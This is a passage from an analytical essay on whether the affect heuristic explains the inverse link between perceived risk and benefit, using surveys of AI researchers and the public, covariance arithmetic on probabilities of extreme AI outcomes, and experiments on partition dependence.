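The information experiment is fully consistent with students reporting benefits after subtracting risks. If they do, those who learn that nuclear power is safer should raise their benefit rating, as they did. Finucane and colleagues compared the affect heuristic with a different hypothesis, that people judge risks and benefits entirely separately, and the results are hard to reconcile with that one.

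The League of Women Voters study addressed the problem most directly by telling raters to judge gross benefits and gross risks, and the inverse link largely disappeared. This hints that subtracting one from the other explains some of the link in other studies, but the items, scales and raters also differed. A proper test would give two groups the same list and tell only one group to ignore risks when rating benefits and benefits when rating risks.

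People may also infer a technology's benefits from its risks, or the reverse. A reader who learns that food preservatives are safer than expected might think they are well made and therefore probably useful too. Efendic and colleagues found some support for this, since the change in the first rating statistically explained part of the texts' effect on the second. However, a single feeling that changed both ratings would produce the same result, and the team had not planned this analysis in advance.

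Efendic and colleagues also raise a simpler possibility, that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. If both ratings express approval or disapproval, they will move in opposite directions. In practice this would be close to the affect heuristic, but the mistake would lie in how people understood the question, and a more specific question might prevent it.

Trust may also explain the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, describe earlier research in which people's trust in the competence of authorities was correlated with the risks and benefits they perceived. Someone who thinks the nuclear regulator is competent has reason to expect fewer accidents and a more reliable supply of electricity than someone who thinks it is incompetent. The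 two would show the inverse link even if neither had any feelings about reactors. Trust could therefore explain differences between people, but it doesn't easily explain why reading a text about waste storage would change someone's opinion of the benefits.

Memory may also affect how people judge risk. Newswise summarises an experiment by Emir Efendić in which 143 people's risk judgments were more strongly related to the examples they could recall than to how the risk made them feel. Recalling more occurrences also changed people's feelings, so judging by memory and judging by feeling are hard to separate.

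The affect heuristic is a plausible explanation, but the experiments have not ruled out several others. Neither version of the information experiment established that the texts worked by changing how readers felt about the technology. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the inverse link "could also occur due to a more cognitive explanation".

This matters for the dread argument, which holds only if feelings cause the link between researchers' estimates of harm and benefit. If that link existed only because some researchers trust AI companies more than others do, it would reflect a belief about the world that could be tested against evidence.

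### Whether experts do the same

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and most had no special knowledge of what they were rating. Experts know more facts, so they have less need for a shortcut. They also tend to have strong opinions about their own field.

Skagerlund and colleagues mention a study in which professional financial traders did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test than other bank employees and people outside finance. So some professions may attract or train people who resist their first reactions. This evidence is indirect, since the test doesn't involve judging risks and benefits.

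Paul Slovic and several colleagues surveyed British toxicologists, whose job is to assess the dangers of chemicals, and found the same inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The toxicologists also tended to give higher risk ratings to the chemicals they felt worse about, even when the question specified a very small exposure, so professional knowledge evidently doesn't prevent either pattern.

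Two other teams compared specialists with the public, Lucia Savadori and colleagues on uses of biotechnology in 2004 and Michael Siegrist and colleagues on uses of nanotechnology in 2007. In both studies, the specialists saw less risk on average. This doesn't show whether the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit is weaker among specialists, because those who see more benefit could still see less risk than their colleagues do. Specialists might see less risk because they know more or because they like the field, and the averages don't show which.

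None of these studies asked participants, expert or not, for a probability distribution over outcomes. Participants ranked items, scored them against each other or picked a point on a scale. A toxicologist who rates a chemical as both very risky and very beneficial has not said how likely it is to cause a disaster or to save a great many lives.

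## Ratings of AI's risks and benefits by experts and the public

Several recent surveys have asked AI researchers how risky and how useful they find AI, without asking for probabilities. The most detailed is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), from RWTH Aachen University in Germany. It compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. In both groups, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, but this link was much weaker among the experts.

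One possible reason is that people who know a technology well rely less on an overall good or bad feeling about it. The study supports this idea less than it seems to, partly because the difference between the groups disappears when the results are calculated another way.

The study first appeared as a preprint, whose figures follow, and then as a peer-reviewed article, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

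### Scenarios and scales

Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or be in ten years, such as "promotes innovation" and "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on likelihood, personal risk, harm to society, usefulness, and how positive or negative it would be if the scenario came true. The team left the ratings of harm to society out of its analysis because they were so similar to the ratings of personal risk, so "risk" in the results means personal risk.

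Participants answered on six-point scales between two opposites, such as "useless" and "useful", and the team converted the answers to a range from −100% to +100%. A risk score of 30% means that the average answer was somewhat on the "high risk" side of the middle, not that there is a 30% chance of harm. Because risk and benefit had separate scales, participants could rate a scenario high on both.

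On average, the experts gave the scenarios 19.3% for risk and 15.3% for benefit. The public saw more risk (34.7%) and less benefit (−5.2%).

A survey company recruited the public sample to resemble the German population and paid each person about one euro. The experts were a convenience sample: the team emailed about 450 AI researchers, some from its own networks, and encouraged them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 who took part, half had worked in AI for five years or less. Only 57 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, while the rest chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge".

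The typical expert finished the survey, which included 75 ratings, in 9.5 minutes. Each rating therefore took less than eight seconds on average, not much longer than the 5.5 seconds that students took without time pressure in the experiment by Finucane and colleagues. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their survey captured emotional reactions more than careful weighing of outcomes.

### Comparing people and comparing scenarios

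The team compared people by averaging each participant's ratings over their 15 scenarios and testing whether those with higher average risk ratings had lower average benefit ratings. It compared scenarios by averaging each scenario's ratings over everyone in the group who had seen it. The table shows both sets of results. The weights come from a statistical model that uses risk and benefit to predict overall value (how positive or negative participants found the scenarios).

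| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparing people** | | |
| Correlation of risk with benefit | −0.295 | −0.639 |
| Weight of risk | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| **Comparing scenarios** | | |
| Correlation of risk with benefit | −0.534 | −0.524 |
| Weight of risk | −0.483 | −0.504 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.795 | 0.710 |

Across individuals, risk ratings account for about 9% of the variation in benefit ratings among experts and about 41% among the public. The correlation between the two ratings has a 95% confidence interval of −0.45 to −0.12 for experts and −0.67 to −0.60 for the public. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

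Experts' overall judgments also depended less on risk than the public's did. If two experts gave the same benefit rating but one rated the risk 10 points higher, the model predicts that expert's overall rating would be about 2 points lower. For two members of the public, the predicted difference is about 3.6 points. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does.

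Across scenarios, however, experts and the public were equally inclined to see the riskier ones as less beneficial, and both groups gave risk nearly the same weight. In their appendix, Brauner and colleagues report these weights and describe them as approximately equal, but conclude that risk influences experts less. Their scenario results don't support that conclusion.

### Possible reasons for the weaker link among experts

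The experts may have differed less than the public in how much they liked AI. A random sample of Germans includes people who dislike almost all AI and people who welcome nearly all of it. If the first group rates most scenarios as risky and useless and the second rates them as safe and useful, ratings of risk and benefit will have a strong negative correlation across people. AI researchers probably have a narrower range of attitudes, because few people who dislike AI spend their careers on it. The correlation would then be weaker among researchers even if they were just as prone as anyone else to judge risk and benefit by a single feeling.

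Language is a less convincing explanation. The experts answered in English and the public in German, and 87 of the 119 experts were in Germany or the Netherlands, so many of them were probably using a second language. Misunderstandings would add noise to their ratings and so weaken the correlations. But enough noise to shrink the correlation between risk and benefit from −0.64 to −0.30 would probably also have halved the correlation between benefit and overall value. That correlation was still 0.71 among experts and 0.87 among the public.

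The random selection of scenarios can't explain the gap either, because it makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Two people with identical opinions would have different averages if one happened to get "destroys humanity" and the other "improves our health". People generally rated the riskier scenarios as less beneficial, so random selection would produce a correlation of about −0.53 even in a group that agreed about everything. This pulls both groups' correlations towards −0.53.

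The groups also differed in ways unrelated to AI. The experts were younger than the public (median age 36.5 versus 51) and more likely to be men (78% versus 48%). A fairer test of expertise would compare the 57 self-described experts and authorities with the 62 researchers who claimed less knowledge. The team has published its data, so others could run this test, but it could detect only a large difference because the groups are so small.

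PsyPost, a psychology news site, attributes the inverse link in both groups to the affect heuristic. Brauner and colleagues more cautiously suggest that people may adjust their judgments of risk and benefit to fit together because mixed views are uncomfortable. Unlike an experiment, the survey can't show which explanation is right.

### Scenarios that are both risky and useful

Experts generally saw riskier scenarios as less beneficial, but they rated some scenarios high on both risk and benefit. The table shows a few examples.

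| "In 10 years, AI…" | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit | Public: risk | Public: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can optimize itself | 30.4% | 58.0% | 43.0% | 11.6% |
| prevents crimes | 32.2% | 34.4% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| becomes part of the human body | 26.4% | 41.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | −34.5% | 75.9% | 2.3% | 29.4% |
| independently writes scientific articles | 42.0% | −19.8% | 33.6% | 8.5% |
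| is misused by criminals | 77.8% | −61.9% | 68.4% | −27.0% |
| destroys humanity | 30.7% | −76.0% | 42.3% | −29.4% |

Experts and the public each gave 29 of the 71 scenarios average scores above zero for both risk and benefit, though not all the same ones. Experts scored eight scenarios at 20% or higher on both, but the public scored only three that high.

Like the survey medians, these averages don't show how many people gave high ratings on both scales. They imply only that at least about 7% of the experts who rated "can optimize itself" put both its risk and its benefit above the middle of the scale, though the true share is probably much higher. Each scenario also had only about 25 expert ratings, so an average could easily be off by 10 or 20 points.

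The experts rated "destroys humanity" as no riskier than "can optimize itself", probably because many of them took likelihood into account when they rated risk. They thought the destruction of humanity very unlikely within ten years, giving it −76.0% for likelihood, and the question about risk, unlike the one about overall value, didn't tell them to assume that the scenario came true. An expert who considered extinction the worst possible outcome could therefore still give it a modest risk score.

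The benefit ratings have a different problem, which is that some scenarios are good or bad by definition. "Destroys humanity" and "is misused by criminals" describe harms, so it makes sense to rate their benefits low, while "improves our health" describes a benefit. Like cocaine and shoplifting on the Swedish list, such scenarios make the correlation more negative regardless of how people feel.

Roughly 27 of the 71 scenarios name a harm or a good outright, though another reader might sort a few differently. In the published averages for the other 44, risk and benefit correlate at about −0.4 in both groups, compared with about −0.5 across all 71. Loaded wording therefore explains some, but not most, of the inverse link.

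The rest could come from reasoning rather than feelings. Many of the remaining scenarios describe AI watching or controlling people, and someone could reasonably think that an AI that "supervises our private life" would be both dangerous and of little use.

Experts weren't always more favourable than the public. They saw more risk and less benefit in AI that writes scientific articles. They may know more about what could go wrong, or they may dislike the idea of a machine doing their work.

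### Surveys that ask for an overall balance

Larger surveys of AI researchers often ask respondents to choose between a favourable and an unfavourable view of AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States who had written papers for or presented at AI conferences. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years (56% against 17%).

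Respondents couldn't report both high excitement and high concern on a question about which was greater, but other questions let them express both. 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, and 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it, so at least 46% gave both answers. These are milder than hopes of human flourishing and fears of extinction, but they show that many experts who expect to gain from AI also worry about it.

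*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024 with a response rate of 7.6%. When asked to compare AI's benefits with its risks, 87% thought the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Researchers could choose "balanced" whether they saw enormous risks and enormous benefits or thought AI wouldn't matter much.

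O'Donovan and colleagues also gave researchers separate lists of possible benefits and harms, so they could select many of each. The researchers differed from the British public mainly on benefits. Fewer than 1% of them said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This suggests that people can see more benefit in AI without seeing less harm.

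The same survey asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only about 3% named an existential risk such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive. The result is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, but we can infer little from it about how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already widespread, so the result is compatible with the five-outcome surveys.

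### Researchers who see high risks and high benefits

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a study of 2,352 AI scientists in 2025. Among surveys that don't ask for probabilities, theirs comes closest to measuring whether the same people expect both benefits and harms. They asked about risks and benefits separately, so respondents could rate both high. They then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results.

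| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The "ambivalent" group saw both high risks and high benefits. It was the largest group among the scientists and about twice as common among them as among the public. The shares depend on how the statistical method grouped people, so they are not a count of everyone who scored above a fixed threshold on both scales.

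Ambivalence, like joint expectation, can be common even where perceived risk and benefit are inversely linked. If "positive" means high benefit and low risk, and "sceptical" means low benefit and high risk, then about two thirds of the scientists who saw high benefit also saw high risk, compared with nearly all of those who saw little benefit. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the "ambiguous" group, but it fits the Aachen finding of an inverse link among experts.

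In Bao's 2022 dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, AI scientists saw more benefit from AI than the public did, but a similar level of risk. Brauner and colleagues found that experts saw both more benefit and less risk. The evidence is fairly consistent that AI researchers see more benefit than the public, but mixed on whether they see less risk.

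Members of the public, like experts, have mixed feelings about AI. In a British survey described by King's College London, many people recognised its uses but worried about its downsides, and even those who used it most were ambivalent.

The University College London survey is also weak evidence that some researchers who expect more good from AI worry more about catastrophe. About half the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, which usually refers to AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. According to Tech Brew (2025), researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to see more benefits than risks overall. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of them named existential risk or the difficulty of keeping AI in line with human values as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not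 think AGI was inevitable.

Researchers who expect AGI may differ from their colleagues mainly in giving more weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. But only a small percentage of either group named catastrophe as their worry, and some of the difference between the groups may arise because researchers were asked for only one worry. Among researchers who did not consider AGI inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. Some who named hype may also have been worried about catastrophe.

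## Whether the two findings measure the same thing

In risk research, participants usually rate how risky and how beneficial something is on two separate scales, while in the five-outcome question, researchers divide 100% among possible futures. Because of this difference, a person whose opinions and feelings stayed the same could look one-sided in a risk study and open-minded in the AI survey. The share of researchers who expect both extremes therefore can't contradict the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit. A correlation between the probabilities researchers gave the two extreme outcomes would be a fairer comparison, though the 100% limit distorts that too.

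### Ratings and probabilities

Cars get people to work, and they also kill people in crashes. Someone can rate cars high on both benefit and risk without being unsure about either, because both ratings can be correct.

The extremely good and extremely bad outcomes of HLMI can't both happen, since the question is about its overall impact in the long run. A researcher who gives 30% to each thinks either could well happen, but doesn't know which will.

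Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will cure most diseases and keep dictators in power indefinitely, and thinks the two roughly cancel out. She would rate both risk and benefit high on separate scales, but on the five-outcome question she would put 100% on "more or less neutral" and give no probability to either extreme. A colleague thinks HLMI is equally likely to bring almost nothing but good or almost nothing but harm. He would probably give the same two high ratings, but he would split his 100% equally between the extremes. Two researchers can therefore give the same ratings even when their answers to the five-outcome question don't overlap.

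A risk rating also mixes likelihood with severity, since someone may call a risk high because they think the harm is likely or because it would be severe. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in another of their questions, which asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve. Their five-outcome question specifies roughly how bad the worst outcome is, so respondents estimate only its probability.

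To apply the affect heuristic to the survey, we have to assume that a warm feeling about AI raises the probability people give to the extremely good outcome and lowers the probability they give to the extremely bad one. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives didn't test it, because their participants didn't give probabilities.

### Balance, spread and the sign of the correlation

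Let G be the probability a respondent gives to the extremely good outcome and X the probability they give to the extremely bad one. Their spread is G + X and their balance is G − X. The variance (var) of a quantity measures how much it differs between respondents. The covariance (cov) of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The standard rules for sums and differences are:

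var(G + X) = var(G) + var(X) + 2 cov(G, X)

var(G − X) = var(G) + var(X) − 2 cov(G, X)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 4 cov(G, X), so:

cov(G, X) = [var(G + X) − var(G − X)] / 4

A correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to +1, so the two always have the same sign. The correlation between hope and fear is therefore negative if respondents differ more in balance than in spread, and positive if they differ more in spread. This is true whatever led people to give their answers.

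Four invented respondents show how it works. The numbers are percentages, except for balance, which is in percentage points.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Ben | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Cora | 30 | 40 | 20 | 8 | 2 | +28 | 32 |
| Dan | 2 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 30 | −28 | 32 |

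Ana and Ben are both evenly balanced, but Ana thinks HLMI would change nearly everything and Ben doesn't. Ana gives more than Ben to both extremes, so the correlation for this pair is +1. Cora and Dan agree on how likely an extreme outcome is and disagree about which one it would be, so their correlation is −1. (With only two people, a correlation is always +1 or −1 unless they give the same answer for one of the outcomes, so only the sign means anything here.)

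Across all four, the variance is about 655 for spread and 392 for balance. The covariance is a quarter of the difference between these variances, about 66, which corresponds to a correlation of about +0.25.

Cora and Dan might disagree only because she likes AI and he dreads it. The affect heuristic would then fully explain their disagreement, but the correlation across the group would still be positive because the gap between Ana and Ben is larger.

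The same identity applies to ratings. Brauner and colleagues found that ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.295 among AI experts and −0.639 among the public. If the two ratings varied about equally between people, the variance of balance was about 1.8 times that of spread among the experts and about 4.5 times among the public. So even the experts differed more in whether they favoured AI than in how much they thought was at stake.

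Their survey also hints at what spread consists of. Members of the public who thought the scenarios more likely tended to see both more risk (a correlation of +0.21) and more benefit (+0.14) in them. Among the experts, likelihood was more strongly correlated with benefit (+0.40), while its correlation with risk (+0.14) was weak enough that it could be chance. Expecting AI to do a great deal seems to push both ratings up, at least among the public, which partly hides the inverse link between them. Holding the likelihood ratings statistically constant strengthens the experts' correlation between risk and benefit from about −0.30 to about −0.39, though the exact size of that change is uncertain with only 119 experts.

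The AI Impacts survey contains a few similar hints. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, which is a difference in spread, but they made up only about a tenth of respondents. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else. They gave the extremely good outcome a median of 15%, compared with 10% for those who took theirs in North America. Both groups gave the extremely bad outcome a median of 5%, but on the separate question about extinction, the median was 10% for the Asia group and 5% for the North America group. This could be another difference in spread, but only if the extinction question measures their fears better than the five-outcome question does.

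### The effect of dividing 100%

Rating scales have no fixed total, so a participant can raise one rating without changing the other. On the five-outcome question, a participant can give more points to one outcome only by taking them from the others.

Suppose two researchers agree that if HLMI doesn't turn out extremely badly, there is a one in four chance that it turns out extremely well. The first gives the extremely bad outcome a 4% chance, so the extremely good outcome gets a quarter of the remaining 96%, or 24%. The second gives the extremely bad outcome a 40% chance, so the extremely good outcome gets a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 15%. The second researcher is more worried and less hopeful, even though the two disagree only about how likely the extremely bad outcome is.

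Hypothetical respondents who divide their 100% at random, favouring no outcome, would show how large this effect is. Statisticians often describe such divisions with a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. A computer can generate each division by drawing five positive random numbers independently from the same gamma distribution and scaling them to add up to 100. Each outcome then averages 20%, and no pair of outcomes is more closely related than any other.

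Even so, the correlation between any two of the five outcomes is −0.25. The outcomes always total 100%, so the variance of the total is zero. It is also the sum of five equal variances, one for each outcome, and twenty equal covariances, one for each ordered pair of outcomes. For these to add up to zero, each covariance must be −1/4 of a variance, which gives a correlation of −0.25. The correlation would be −0.5 with three outcomes and −1 with two, because with only two, any increase in one would mean an equal decrease in the other.

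Random answers to the five-outcome question would therefore produce a correlation of −0.25 between hope and fear, so the benchmark is −0.25 rather than zero. That result would not by itself be evidence of the inverse link found in risk research. A correlation of −0.05 would mean that hope and fear go together more than they would from the arithmetic alone.

Researchers favour some outcomes over others, so the symmetric version doesn't quite fit their answers either. A Dirichlet distribution with the 2023 averages, 23% for extremely good and 9% for extremely bad, gives a correlation of about −0.17. This is weaker than in the symmetric version because the extremely bad outcome usually gets a small share of the probability and so takes little from the others. Real answers cluster at zero and at round numbers, which this distribution ignores, so −0.17 is only a rough guide.

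We can make zero the benchmark again by dividing each respondent's probability for the extremely good outcome by the probability left over from the extremely bad one, or G / (100 − X). This share is a quarter for both of the researchers who agreed about everything but the worst outcome. Under a Dirichlet distribution, it is independent of X. For Ana, Ben, Cora and Dan, its correlation with X is about +0.49, so the fixed total obscured part of the tendency for their hopes and fears to rise together.

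The paper by Grace and colleagues does not give the correlation between the two extremes, either raw or adjusted, but they have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could calculate it quickly. The percentages in the paper can't replace it, because they don't show how much respondents varied in balance and in spread.

The same data could be checked another way, because nearly everyone in 2023 also answered one of three separate questions about extinction. Those answers don't have to share 100% with the extremely good outcome, so a higher number for one wouldn't automatically force a lower number for the other. The answers would still constrain each other logically, since someone who is 90% sure that HLMI would bring flourishing can hardly give extinction 30%. But most people could vary one answer without contradicting the other. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, 26% of respondents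 gave at least 25% on the extinction questions, and someone who answers 25% can still consistently think flourishing more likely than not.

### Measures of ambivalence

Psychologists who study ambivalence, or mixed feelings about the same thing, have dealt with a related problem. On a single scale from bad to good, people who feel strongly both ways end up in the middle, next to people who don't care. In 1972 Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two. Participants first rate how good something is while ignoring anything bad about it, then how bad it is while ignoring anything good.

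One common formula takes the average of the two ratings and subtracts the gap between them. On scales from 0 to 10, someone who answers 8 and 8 scores 8, someone who answers 2 and 2 scores 2, and someone who answers 8 and 2 scores −1. A high score requires both ratings to be high and close together.

For the five-outcome question, this formula is half the spread minus the size of the balance. Ana scores 40, Ben 5, and Cora and Dan −12 each. These scores seem to describe the four people better than the count behind the 64% figure, which would treat them all alike because all four gave both extremes more than zero.

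Even with the formula, uncertainty is not the same as mixed feelings. Ana might feel no conflict about AI and simply think the evidence could support either extreme. Someone who finds AI both wonderful and dreadful may feel torn, but a person can consistently give two incompatible futures a 20% chance each. This may be one reason joint expectation is so common.

Luye Bao and colleagues found that about 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. Their survey is closer to Kaplan's approach because it measured risks and benefits separately. Compared with the 64% figure, it is stronger evidence that many researchers see AI as both dangerous and useful, but weaker evidence that they think either extinction or flourishing is a real possibility.

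### A strong and a weak affect account

The affect heuristic could influence researchers' answers. On a strong account, a person has one overall feeling about AI and so expects only one extreme. A researcher who dreads AI would give extinction a substantial probability and flourishing none, and an enthusiast would do the reverse.

About two thirds of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, which is evidence against the strong account. Some of them may have added 1% as a formality, but roughly half of the net optimists and roughly half of the net pessimists gave the opposite extreme at least 5%. The strong account might still fit some of the other third, although that group also includes people who gave no probability to either extreme.

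However, the experiments don't support such a strong claim. In the experiment by Finucane and colleagues, students who read about nuclear power's good safety record still rated both its risk and its benefit above 6 out of 10 on average. Even if the text changed their feelings, they saw the technology as having both large dangers and large uses.

On a weak account, feelings only shift the balance between the two extremes. Suppose a calm researcher would give 20% to the extremely good outcome and 10% to the extremely bad one, and dread changes this to 14% and 16%. The total is 30% in both cases, and the researcher shows joint expectation in both, even on a 10% threshold. But dread has raised the estimate of catastrophe by more than half, which is a serious distortion for anyone using the estimate as evidence. The joint figures don't count against this account, and the dread argument needs nothing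 stronger.

A correlation from the open data wouldn't settle whether the weak account is right. If the correlation is well below the benchmark, the weak account could explain it, but so could disagreement about evidence. Researchers who think advanced AI will be hard to control have good reason to give the best outcome less probability and the worst more, however they feel. A correlation above the benchmark wouldn't rule out the weak account, because large differences in spread can hide the effect of feelings, as they did with Cora and Dan.

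An experiment would be more informative. One group of AI researchers could read a text that describes only the dangers of AI, and a control group could read something unrelated, before both answer the five-outcome question. The result would be complicated by the fact that the five probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising the probability of the extremely bad outcome has to lower others. If the text raised it from 10% to 19%, the other four would fall from a total of 90% to 81%. An extremely good outcome at 20% would drop to 18% if all four fell in proportion. If it dropped to 12% instead, while the middle outcomes barely changed, that would suggest that the text had changed how respondents felt about AI as a whole, or that they had inferred from its dangers that great benefits were less likely.

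## How the wording and categories of a question change the answer

Even researchers who read nothing beforehand may answer differently depending on which outcomes a question lists. The five-outcome question requires everyone, including people who expect neither extinction nor flourishing, to give a probability for each. Someone who finds both far-fetched might still give each 5%, because they are listed and zero feels overconfident. If many researchers did this, their reported expectation of both extremes came partly from the questionnaire itself.

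"Partition dependence" is psychologists' term for this drift towards an even split across the listed categories. The effect seems to be real, though weaker than the first experiments suggested. It could explain many of the answers of 5% or less, but it less easily explains why 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%.

### Sunday's weather and a job application

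In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked about the same weather event in two ways. They asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't. They also asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven, one for each day. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and splits their belief evenly among the possibilities would answer 50% to the first question and about 14% to the second. Fox and Rottenstreich call this even split the ignorance prior.

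Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of these experiments and summarise the original results in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. In the first experiment, 94 people answered the Sunday question and two others like it, about a lacrosse league and a share price. When the wording suggested a long list of days, teams or companies, 49% of answers matched an even split over that list, compared with 19% when the wording suggested only two possibilities.

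The longer list might have made people give lower numbers. To rule this out, Fox and Rottenstreich asked another 42 people whether the week's warmest day would fall on a weekday. An even split between weekday and weekend gives 50%, while an even split across the seven days gives five sevenths, or 71%. This time the seven-way wording produced the higher average, 72% against 61%.

People also leaned towards the even split when they had information about the case. In a third experiment, 73 people learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and read part of a letter that described one applicant as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of getting an offer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the other wording.

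Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a method that risk analysts often use with experts. The analyst lists events that cover every possibility without overlapping, and the expert gives each one a probability, as in the five-outcome question. Fox and Clemen found that the answers lean towards equal probabilities for whichever events the analyst lists.

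### A model of the even split

A simple model treats each answer as a mixture of what the person believes and the even split:

answer = w × belief + (1 − w)/n

Here n is the number of categories and w is the weight on the person's own belief, from 0 (they ignore it and split probability evenly across the categories) to 1 (they report it exactly). If w is 0.75 and a question has five categories, the even split adds 0.25/5, or 5 percentage points, to every answer. Someone who believes catastrophe and flourishing are both impossible therefore reports 5% for each, and they appear in the survey among the people who expect both extremes.

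The experiments give a rough idea of w's size. If two randomly chosen groups hold the same beliefs on average but see different wordings, 1 − w is the gap between their average answers divided by the gap between the two wordings' even splits. The table shows this calculation for Ding and Feldman's 603 American participants.

| Question | Even splits | Average answers | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
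| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% and 14% | 32% and 27% | 0.85 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% and 14% | 28% and 25% | 0.92 |
| IBM has the best day of 30 stocks | 50% and 3% | 20% and 18% | 0.96 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% and 71% | 57% and 67% | 0.53 |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% and 10% | 60% and 48% | 0.69 |

The five values average about 0.79, so 0.75 is a reasonable guess, but they vary a lot and the model doesn't predict the value for a given question. They may also understate the lean towards an even split. About a third of the people who saw the two-way wording of the Sunday question still answered close to one in seven, so the wording evidently didn't change the list of possibilities they had in mind.

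Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, but they found no reliable effect on the IBM question, or on a choice between a sure $10 and a possible $50 that depended on IBM's share price. The lacrosse result passed one statistical test and failed another. Ding and Feldman also decided after seeing the data that two successes out of three would count as a success for the first experiment. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed, which seems more accurate.

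The five-outcome question asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists, but this probably doesn't stop them from starting with equal probabilities. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition-Edit-Count*, propose that people answer conditional questions by eliminating the events that the condition excludes and then counting the rest. The existence of HLMI excludes none of the five outcomes, so a respondent who reasons this way still starts from one in five for each.

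If w is 0.75, the 2023 average answer of 9% for the extremely bad outcome implies an average belief of about 5%, since (9 − 5)/0.75 is 5.3. In this model, partition dependence inflates that average by more than half. It hardly affects the average for the extremely good outcome, where an answer of 23% implies a belief of 24%, because 23% is already close to the 20% that an even split among five outcomes would give.

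The individual answers limit how large this effect can be. If everyone had a w of 0.75, nobody would give any outcome less than 5%, but about 42% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome less than that. Some of the same people were among the 36% who gave exactly zero to at least one extreme, which is possible in the model only if w is 1 or the person rounded down. Many respondents therefore moved much less than a quarter of the way towards the even split. Even with a w of 0.75, a researcher who answered 10% would believe the chance was nearly 7%.

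Partition dependence is also less of a problem for the correlation between hope and fear than for the count of people who expect both. If everyone had the same w, differences between respondents would all shrink by the same proportion, and the correlation would not change. If w varies, the correlation could rise or fall.

### Three questions about extinction

The 2023 survey allows a rough test, because AI Impacts assigned its three extinction questions to respondents at random. Each asked for the probability of something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the three versions and the results Grace and colleagues report.

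| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

All three questions have two categories, since AI either causes such a catastrophe or doesn't. The even split is therefore 50%, compared with 20% on the five-outcome question, so the model predicts higher answers. All three means are higher than 9%, as predicted. For the first version, the mean is 7.2 points higher than on the five-outcome question and the even split is 30 points higher, so the calculation used for Sunday's weather gives a w of 0.76.

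That is surprisingly close to the 0.75 in the example, but the match is weak evidence because a model with one adjustable number can always fit one gap. The other two versions of the question give 0.65 and 0.82.

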